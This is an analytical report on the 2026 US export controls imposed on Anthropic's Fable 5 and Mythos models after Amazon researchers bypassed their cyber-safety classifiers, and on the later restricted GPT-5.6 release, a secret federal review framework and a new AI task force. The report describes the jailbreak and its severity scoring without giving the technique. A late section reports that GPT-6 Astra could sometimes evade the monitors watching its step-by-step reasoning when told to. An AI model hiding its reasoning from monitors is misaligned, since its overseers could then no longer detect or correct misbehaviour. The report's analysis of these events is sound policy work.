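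A mistake about one user could have led to a criminal penalty, so Anthropic cut off access for everyone, including Americans at home, to whom the licence requirement did not apply. Officials had spent the day asking for the model to be withdrawn, and the letter achieved this without Commerce having to claim any power to ban a product in the United States. It is unclear whether Lutnick planned this or used the fastest measure available to him.

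The order immediately affected users abroad. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, according to Al Carns, a member of Parliament, and that Trump turned down the British prime minister's request for an exemption.

### Whether the law allowed it

Lutnick cited two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

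The case for the government is fairly simple. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities provided a factual basis for fearing their use by foreign military intelligence. Rozenshtein (2026), writing in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* before the letter became public, considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

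The main objection is that people can use a model without receiving it. A user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's computers. BIS took this view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought BIS did not already have that power.

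The government could reply that access gives away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers this argument by comparing access to a model with sharing object code. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. This is so even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, so it would be odd to treat a chat with Fable 5 more strictly.

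Rozenshtein considers two narrower theories. Commerce could control the weights, which are the clearest example of technology in the legal sense, but this would affect Anthropic's foreign employees, not ordinary users. Or it could treat some of the model's answers as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build or use tools for cyberattacks. That would match the danger officials described much better, but it would make the legality of a general ban depend on how well Fable 5's safeguards worked, which was in dispute. Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular answers.

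Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict ordinary chatbot access. If he is right, Anthropic shut down its best product when the order did not require it to. Few companies facing criminal penalties on a Friday evening would risk relying on that reading.

The order also fits its stated legal basis poorly. Section 744.22 covers ten countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (ArentFox Schiff, *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns*, 2026). Lutnick used it to restrict Canadians and Germans, and his letter did not mention jailbreaks or explain how military intelligence would use the models. An order limited to the ten countries would have been easier to defend but would have achieved less, since Anthropic already prohibited use from within China.

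In a letter to Lutnick dated June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had followed the 2018 act's process for identifying an emerging technology, which involves other agencies and public notice (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether the ability that worried officials was unique to Anthropic's models, and whether Commerce had tested other developers' models against the same standard.

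The free-speech objection comes from earlier encryption cases, in which courts treated published computer code as protected speech. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly for this reason and partly because Congress did not write these powers for publicly accessible AI systems. Harvard Law Review notes that the regulations exempt widely disseminated software, which reflects the same respect for the free flow of information.

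The speech argument looks weaker to me than the access argument, and a court might well have avoided ruling on it. Because Anthropic has never published Fable 5's code or weights, a challenger would have to show that the model's answers are protected speech or that users have a right to receive them. The encryption cases did not settle either point.

No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that used Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to have the order canceled. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic had more at stake than any customer but chose to negotiate. Commerce can still claim the power to issue such orders, and the next company to receive one will have no precedent to rely on.

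### What Amazon's researchers had shown

Most public information about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from an expert Anthropic showed it to. Anthropic said Fable 5 identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The company called the vulnerabilities minor and said they were already known.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Amazon and the government had the same report and could repeat the test, so a false claim would have been risky.

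The outside expert was Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has twice advised the government on cybersecurity. She thought the researchers had got the kind of help that defenders need every day. Software engineers can't repair a flaw they haven't found, and an attacker can also use what they find. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports her view that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defence. She did not deny that the bypass was easy or that attackers could benefit from it, but argued that defenders would benefit more.

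About 100 security professionals took a similar position in an open letter. They conceded that Anthropic's models "are quite good at finding flaws and weaponizing exploits" but argued that other models could do the same work. Fortune (2026) reported that some other observers thought Anthropic might have been reckless to release Fable 5 without strong enough safeguards.

Officials were not persuaded by the comparison with weaker models. One told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they fell below the level Mythos had reached. On this view, the strength of the model behind the safeguards matters more than the specific flaws Amazon's researchers found. If the researchers could get past the classifiers so easily, a determined attacker might find another way to get the model's full help with an attack. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability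 of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic replied that the researchers had only reached the outer layer of its defences. Its classifiers block three kinds of request: those that are clearly dangerous, those that could serve either attack or defence, and those that are probably harmless but are blocked as a safety margin. Anthropic said Amazon's finding fell within the safety margin, and that the technique gave no access to the abilities that set Mythos apart, such as linking several flaws into a complete attack.

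The available evidence favors Anthropic in the dispute over what the researchers found. The officials' fear of what somebody might find next is harder to dismiss. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by late 2025, and Anthropic expects that people will eventually find them in models like Fable 5. But officials could have known this before June 9, when, according to Anthropic, they let the launch go ahead. Amazon's report gave them an example of a weakness that people in the field already expected.

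The government may also have had classified evidence. The Economist reported that Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had described a briefing from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. Warner said Mythos had broken into "almost all" of the government's classified systems within hours. This happened during a controlled test, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems*. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI* corrected social media posts that treated the test as a real break-in.

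This is a senator's account of what a general told him, and the test conditions are not public. The model may have started with access that a real attacker would not have. If the account is roughly right, it helps explain why officials put Mythos in a class of its own. But it covers only the underlying model's abilities, so it doesn't show how well Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using them.

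### Scoring the bypass

When the controls ended, Anthropic proposed a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. The draft, which it was writing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, has four criteria. Anthropic did not publish a full score for Amazon's finding, so the ratings below are a judgement based on the public accounts.

| Criterion | What gives a high score | Amazon's finding |
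|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives help far beyond existing tools | Low: weaker models gave the same help |
| Breadth | One technique works for many offensive tasks or targets | Low to medium: it found several flaws and produced one exploit demonstration |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes little effort to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Medium: the bypass was simple, but the researchers did further work by hand |
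| Discoverability | Anyone can work out or obtain the technique | High: it needed little expertise, and the press soon described it |

The breadth rating is the least certain. Anthropic calls the jailbreak narrow because it worked for one kind of task. However, breadth also depends on the number of targets, and a technique that finds flaws in one program might work on many others. Amazon's full report would probably show whether the researchers tried it on other programs.

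Anthropic had not specified how to combine the four criteria, and the overall result depends on the method. Suppose the ratings, on a scale from one to five, are 1, 2, 3 and 5. Their average is 2.75, a little below the middle of the scale. Their product is 30, only about 5% of the maximum of 625. Multiplication makes more sense for the first criterion, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm however easy it is to find.

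An official could reasonably object to the criteria. Anthropic drafted them after the dispute, and its case is strongest on the first criterion. Measuring the gain against other companies' models also risks letting standards fall together as every model improves, a risk Stelling and colleagues identified in safety frameworks. The criteria rate jailbreaks that somebody has already found, while officials seem to have worried most about those nobody had found yet.

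### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, but the talks had stalled by the next day. Press accounts suggested that the government wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. On June 18 Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint method for judging future jailbreaks.

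Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz (2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*) that Amodei stayed in the background, which reduced friction.

On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" without a licence. An annex listed the partners, which numbered more than 100 American institutions according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed restricted for four more days, even though it had stronger safeguards. Officials could review and approve a list of users for Mythos 5, which was impossible for a product open to the public.

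Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30. His letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for bringing it back and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm had represented Legion LegalTech in its lawsuit, but this criticism follows from the letter's terms as the paper describes them.

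Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It would also provide computing power and staff for joint research. These commitments did not require Anthropic to wait for approval before releasing a model, though after June 12 it would have been risky to release one over an official's objection.

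The technical remedy was a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only one known technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which Anthropic acknowledged without saying how many more. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and the extra false alarms suggest that she was at least partly right.

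This remedy is odd because Opus 4.8 answers when the classifier blocks a request, and Anthropic's own tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic was right that the bypass was harmless, the classifier inconvenienced programmers for very little gain in safety. It also addressed only a small part of the danger if officials were right to fear the full power of the underlying model, because it blocked just one way to reach it. The wider commitments may therefore have done more than the classifier to end the dispute.

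According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's own account might contain qualifications that Anthropic left out. If Anthropic's summary is fair, experts inside the Commerce Department thought highly of the same safeguards whose weakness had led the department to act. Perhaps CAISI only tested them after June 12, or perhaps nobody asked for its opinion that Friday. Both judgements could also be right, since even the industry's strongest safeguards might not be strong enough for a model this capable.

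### Whether politics explains the order

Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court over the supply chain designation when Lutnick's letter arrived. The designation barred the armed forces from using the company's models and barred contractors from using them on Pentagon work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and defended throwing Anthropic out of the Pentagon, writing that "every passing day proves why that was the right move."

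A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was "completely unrelated", and Sacks also denied a connection. These denials are weak evidence on their own, but other facts support them. Bessent and Lutnick ran the talks, while Hegseth voiced support from outside. Relations with Anthropic had also improved since April, at the White House's initiative. If officials mainly wanted to punish the company, it is hard to explain why they let Fable 5 launch at all, didn't restrict Anthropic's other models and restored access within three weeks. The Pentagon dispute more plausibly explains why officials gave Anthropic so little benefit of the doubt.

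They complained bitterly about the company's manner. "They screwed us," said one official, who felt that colleagues had taken a risk by giving Anthropic another chance. Another source described the company as overconfident and dismissive, and told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". Coming from the government's side, that remark suggests that the order was a response to how Anthropic handled Amazon's finding as much as to the finding itself. The negotiations went better after Brown took over from Amodei, which supports this reading.

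However, personal friction can't explain why officials were alarmed before they called Anthropic. The company's choice of Moussouris, whom officials regarded as a "radical Democrat", can't explain it either. Kahn raises the possibility that hiring her helped bring on the export controls, but in Axios's account the company hired her after the models had gone offline.

Amazon's role invites suspicion because the company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business and developed models of its own. A warning that took Fable 5 off the market would help Amazon as a developer but hurt it as an investor and a seller. Amazon probably stood to lose more than it gained, so sabotage is an unlikely motive. It might also have feared blame for keeping quiet about a weakness it knew of. The identities of the five other companies are a bigger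 gap in the record, because nobody can assess their motives without knowing who they were.

Fear of China fits the legal text better than any other explanation, because section 744.22 is about foreign military intelligence. Officials already distrusted Anthropic over the South Korean telecom company on its list of Mythos users. The White House told Axios that it had already threatened export controls over that company, but a source close to Anthropic disputed this. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. If so, part of the government wanted export controls before Amazon gave it a reason to impose them.

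Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cautions that the Post's report relied on anonymous sources and that the Post is owned by Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman. The Post disclosed his ownership, and there is no sign that it influenced the story, but the report's claim that the order was already coming makes Amazon's tip look less decisive.

Semafor also reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence officials had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. If officials believed Chinese hackers were using the model, that would explain the 90-minute deadline, but not why they apparently kept this from Anthropic, which was best placed to find and close the hackers' accounts. Fear of China also wouldn't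 explain locking out the British, unless officials thought any foreign user might pass the technology on.

The security explanation accounts for most of the timing. Officials acted within about a day of Jassy's call, Sacks publicly named the ability that worried them, and Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic strengthened the safeguard. Officials also had some basis for treating Mythos differently from its rivals, since the stronger version of Mythos Preview clearly outdid GPT-5.5 in UK AISI's simulated network attack.

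But this explanation does not show why officials didn't restrict GPT-5.5, which could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. It also does not show why the order covered Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use. Anthropic had already given those organisations the version with fewer safeguards, so they did not need a jailbreak, and a weakness in Fable 5's classifiers was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. Worries about who was on the partner list would have been a reason, which suggests that the earlier dispute affected the order's scope even though Amazon's report determined its timing.

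The most likely explanation is that officials acted on a real but overstated security concern, and that distrust of Anthropic made them act faster and more broadly than the evidence justified. Their treatment of OpenAI, which had a comparable model, is one test of this explanation. On June 26, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration was evidently willing to restrict a developer it had no quarrel with. But it made a request of OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched, whereas it gave Anthropic an order with criminal penalties three days after launch.

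## GPT-5.6 and the unpublished review framework

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 organisations because the White House had asked it to limit the launch. Officials issued no order. Thirteen days later, after more government testing, OpenAI opened the model to everyone. Over the next few months the administration turned improvised arrangements like this one into a standing review process, but it has not published the rules.

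### A request two weeks after an order

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI had been previewing them to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. The company thought it might have to release the model in stages but did not expect officials to vet every customer.

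The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Altman also discussed the model on June 24 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had sent Anthropic its licence order twelve days earlier. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. Axios described the request as the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch.

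Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of users. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the partners as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI only told officials who they were. Axios reported that the government had approved them. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) give an account from OpenAI that falls between these two, in which the company shared names and the government gave feedback. The difference would matter only if officials disliked a name that OpenAI wanted to keep, and there is no public example of that. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the organisations' names or even what kind they were, so outsiders can't check whether the choices made sense.

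OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, defenders and partners abroad. It said it had agreed because this looked like the best route to a wide release while the government was still writing the review process that Trump's June order had called for. On X, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

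CAISI ran the additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to proceed. That night, the company announced that all three versions would launch on July 9. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* does not give CAISI's findings or mention any change OpenAI made in response to them.

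### What the restriction rested on

OpenAI's published policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. A model reaches Critical, the top level for cyberattacks, if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

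By OpenAI's account, GPT-5.6 Sol did neither. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not assemble a complete attack on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three versions as High, the level below Critical. OpenAI had first given a model that rating in February, months before the government's first request of this kind, so the rating alone can't explain why officials acted.

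Officials had no duty to use OpenAI's threshold, and there are good reasons not to let a company decide when its own product is dangerous. The source who spoke to Axios gave a different test, saying that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the government wanted to be sure models of that calibre had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's own results support the comparison. On ExploitBench, which tests how well a model turns known flaws into working exploits, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing only about a third as much text. If a jump in capability worried officials in April, they were at least consistent in treating a second model with similar scores as a similar problem.

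The delay's safety benefit is less clear. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an evaluation by the security firm Irregular with OpenAI's cooperation, found Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, which was already in public use. Sol met the goal in 19 of 197 challenges against real, current software and devices. It completed seven of eleven long attack scenarios, including one that GPT-5.5 had not solved. But GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws identified in the evaluation, and a successful attack with Sol cost about the same or slightly more.

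Irregular's results are still alarming in absolute terms. Sol found a flaw in a widely used database that let someone with a read-only account take over the server process. Irregular thought the same work would take an experienced person several days. In another test, the model found a bug fix that programmers had merged 55 minutes before the test began and guessed that the installed version was still vulnerable. It had a working attack about five hours after the merge, four days before users got the fix. Irregular ran these tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

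That leaves safeguards as the best justification for the request. Two more weeks of testing could reveal whether Sol's protections were weaker than its predecessor's. OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 hours of computing on automated attacks against its safeguards, and it planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers before the full launch. The delay may therefore have hurt OpenAI less than Altman's "bad news" suggests.

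OpenAI also gave its own reason for the phased release, saying that benchmarks can't capture every way someone might use the model. This seems to conflict with Altman's statement that the company had planned an open launch. Both could be true if Axios is right that OpenAI expected some staging, but nothing so strict.

None of these reasons applies well to Terra. OpenAI described it as roughly equal to GPT-5.5 at half the price, yet the preview covered it too. Perhaps officials did not distinguish between the versions, or OpenAI preferred to launch the family together.

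### How Anthropic and OpenAI fared

The two cases overlapped in June, which makes them unusually easy to compare.

| | Anthropic (Fable 5, Mythos 5) | OpenAI (GPT-5.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Licence requirement backed by criminal penalties | Request from two White House offices |
| Notice | 90 minutes, three days after launch | Before launch, following a month of previews |
| Time without public access | June 12 to July 1 | June 26 to July 9 |
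| Tone | Officials complained that the company had "screwed" them | Officials supported a wide release if testing raised no concerns |
| Result | Worldwide shutdown, then written commitments and a right to reimpose the licence | About 20 partners, then a full release |

Poor relations with Anthropic help explain the first four rows. OpenAI had no lawsuit against the Pentagon, and Altman was talking to Lutnick directly, while Anthropic's talks went better without its chief executive. But timing explains at least as much. A developer that has not launched its model can wait, so officials did not need a legal tool to stop GPT-5.6 from reaching the public. In the case of Fable 5, officials were trying to withdraw a product that many people were already using.

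OpenAI was not much more open with the government than Anthropic had been. Officials had tested Fable 5 before its launch too, but in OpenAI's case somebody objected before the model was released. After the trouble on June 12, officials had every reason to raise their concerns before the next launch instead of after it.

The outcomes don't show much favouritism either. On the day OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations, Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100. The public regained access to Fable 5 eight days before it got access to GPT-5.6. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took the request to OpenAI as showing that the government had not been singling Anthropic out. That seems right about the decision to restrict, though it doesn't excuse how officials treated Anthropic.

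Officials could ask OpenAI politely because relations were good, but OpenAI probably agreed partly because of the export controls on Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that those controls served as an implicit threat to every other developer. The progressive think tank has no inside evidence of how OpenAI made its decision, and OpenAI had been working with officials since before June 12. Still, any company asked for a favour two weeks after the government shut down its main competitor's best product would have thought about what might follow a refusal.

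### The August framework

OpenAI accepted the limits on the understanding that a proper procedure was coming. On August 3, a White House official said the agencies had met the June order's deadline for designing one. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirmed that the framework existed, but the official gave no details about it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports, the White House went through the final version with a group of companies that also included Microsoft. Nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the document, so the companies that are supposed to follow the framework have had to work largely from memory.

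What outsiders know comes from people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It excludes open-weight models.
- It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- The government may review a model for 30 days before release. During that time the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on staff access and detailed logs of who uses it.
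- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office is in charge.

Companies at the meeting were also told they should submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This fills a gap in the executive order and should make the tests more informative, but it also means the review happens when a delay would hurt the developer most.

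The framework seems to define a covered model more loosely than the order does. Its reported wording is not limited to cyber ability, unlike the order's threshold, so it could cover a model that was dangerous only in biology, or almost anything a leading laboratory makes. According to one source in Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), the definition amounts to the government telling developers they will know a new frontier model when they make one. Sources also told Axios in September that it was unclear how a company should approach the government and who would review its model.

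OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can probably manage without a published framework, because they talk to officials constantly and know that the framework covers their best models. A smaller developer with a strong new model is in a worse position. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Officials may not mind much, since Axios' sources expected many developers of less advanced models to fall outside the framework.

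The government has a reasonable case for keeping part of this secret. Developers could game a published test, and details of how agencies store unreleased models would help anyone trying to steal them. But the order classified the test and the threshold, not the framework. Asked about this, the White House official told Axios that a document being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That doesn't explain why the framework should be withheld. Spies and hackers seem unlikely to benefit from learning which office makes the decision, how long it has, or how a company can challenge it.

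People on both sides of the debate over regulation criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work", according to Fortune (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted that the administration would end up with something more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden policy it had cancelled.

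CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, although officials had told companies in August to expect a public event promoting it later that month. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

### Less public testing

While the framework stayed secret, the public also began to get less information about the models themselves. CAISI published its preliminary findings on Kimi K3 in July. By November it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

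The same investigation, published in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), found that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name follows an order Trump signed on September 29 that makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

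An informal reporting line may be harmless. The White House had been making these decisions since the spring, and the people deciding about a model would normally talk to the people testing it. But testers who answer to political staff may learn which results are welcome. Published reports partly protect against this because outside experts can check them for weak reasoning or missing tests, but CAISI gave up that protection at about the time it needed it most.

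The silence also makes companies' claims harder to check. Readers already had to take Anthropic's word for CAISI's praise of its safeguards in June. If CAISI no longer publishes, they will have to do the same for every favourable quotation from its testers, and developers will be able to leave out unfavourable results.

UK AISI was the natural substitute, but in August it was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a "trusted partner" with early access. In September the US administration reportedly asked developers to withhold models from British testers. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still treated sharing models with foreign governments as unresolved.

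Officials might have wanted fewer places from which someone could steal an unreleased model. They might also have wanted to learn about new capabilities before any ally did. Without the text of the request, both motives are guesses. If developers comply, British testers will likely see a model late or only after launch, when their findings can no longer influence the release. This would also hurt officials in Washington, because UK AISI has found weaknesses that American testers could then ask developers to fix.

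### GPT-6 Astra and later releases

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first test of whether GPT-5.6 had set a pattern. Astra did cross the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model used previously unknown flaws to break out of a well-defended browser and run commands on the host computer. The model also chained several operating system flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

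OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it improved the safeguards. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company released Astra to selected organisations on September 3, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

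Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, mentions a government request or approval. This looks backwards at first, because officials had visibly held back a model that fell short of OpenAI's highest danger level, but did not visibly intervene a few months later when a model that reached that level was released.

This has at least two possible explanations. Astra may have gone through the new framework, with the government's 30 days falling within the delay OpenAI described as its own. Or officials may have decided that OpenAI's staged release and better safeguards were enough, in which case the company had learned to impose roughly the limits the government would otherwise have requested. The public record does not favour either explanation.

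*Safety overview* also warns that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes could. OpenAI found the model better behaved overall, but a review built around hacking would probably have missed this ability to evade monitoring, because it would have had little reason to look for it.

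Limited releases continued in the autumn. Only selected users had access to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first in late October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. It isn't clear whether officials influenced either release. A restricted launch doesn't prove government involvement, since Anthropic limited Mythos Preview in April without being told to. The government's role in the GPT-5.6 preview is public because people leaked its request and OpenAI then confirmed it. A company that disclosed less could have presented the same launch as ordinary caution.

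Relations with Anthropic remained poor in at least one part of the government. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) noted that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos the day Astra launched. The ban did not apply to ordinary customers.

### Whether the government now licenses models

After reports that it had cleared GPT-5.6, the White House denied that it approves any releases. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the company. The official cited the clause in the June 2 order that disclaims any licensing requirement.

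This is mostly correct as a description of the law, since no statute requires a developer to get approval before a domestic release. But the clause does not limit other powers, as Anthropic had learned on June 12.

The official's denial doesn't settle whether this amounts to de facto licensing, because that depends on how developers behave. OpenAI wanted to release GPT-5.6 widely, held it back at the government's request, and launched it two days after a source reported that the release had been approved. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could, which suggests the company believed the government controlled the date.

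Several people who disagree about much else have called this licensing. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, described an informal regime "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". The Center for American Progress makes the longest case, in an article by Adam Conner. Conner also wrote the October analysis in Lawfare, so the two pieces shouldn't count as independent opinions.

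The think tank mainly fears abuse. It imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The article offers no evidence that anything like these hypothetical cases has happened. More practically, it argues that outsiders would struggle to detect such abuse because neither the criteria nor the names of the trusted partners are public. The article also concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

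An ordinary licensing system would give a developer an application procedure, a deadline and usually a way to appeal. The 2026 arrangement has offered developers less protection, but it has been quick. GPT-5.6 was delayed by 13 days, and few licensing agencies decide anything that fast. The licensing label fits the GPT-5.6 case well, but for Astra and the models after it, the evidence is too thin to tell whether developers waited for permission. A clear test of how voluntary the system is would be a company releasing a model over an official's objection. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said the framework works because companies want to be in the government's "good graces", and a company with that motive is unlikely to release a model over an objection.

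### The SI Force

Responsibility for these decisions has shifted repeatedly. The Treasury took the lead on Mythos, Commerce issued the order against Anthropic, and two White House offices made the request to OpenAI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described an AI team "taking shape on the fly" in June as David Sacks stepped back and another senior adviser prepared to leave.

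The latest body is a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which gives the intelligence agencies a leading role in a field Commerce had hoped to keep control of. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle fast-moving AI. Its deadline is therefore mid-February 2027. It has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and whether developers can control their models. This agenda is much wider than the executive order's test of hacking ability.

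The task force oversees an accord that Trump and leading technology executives reached on September 29. Its provisions include independent audits and protections against models getting into systems they shouldn't (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

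The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force met the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House published the list on X.

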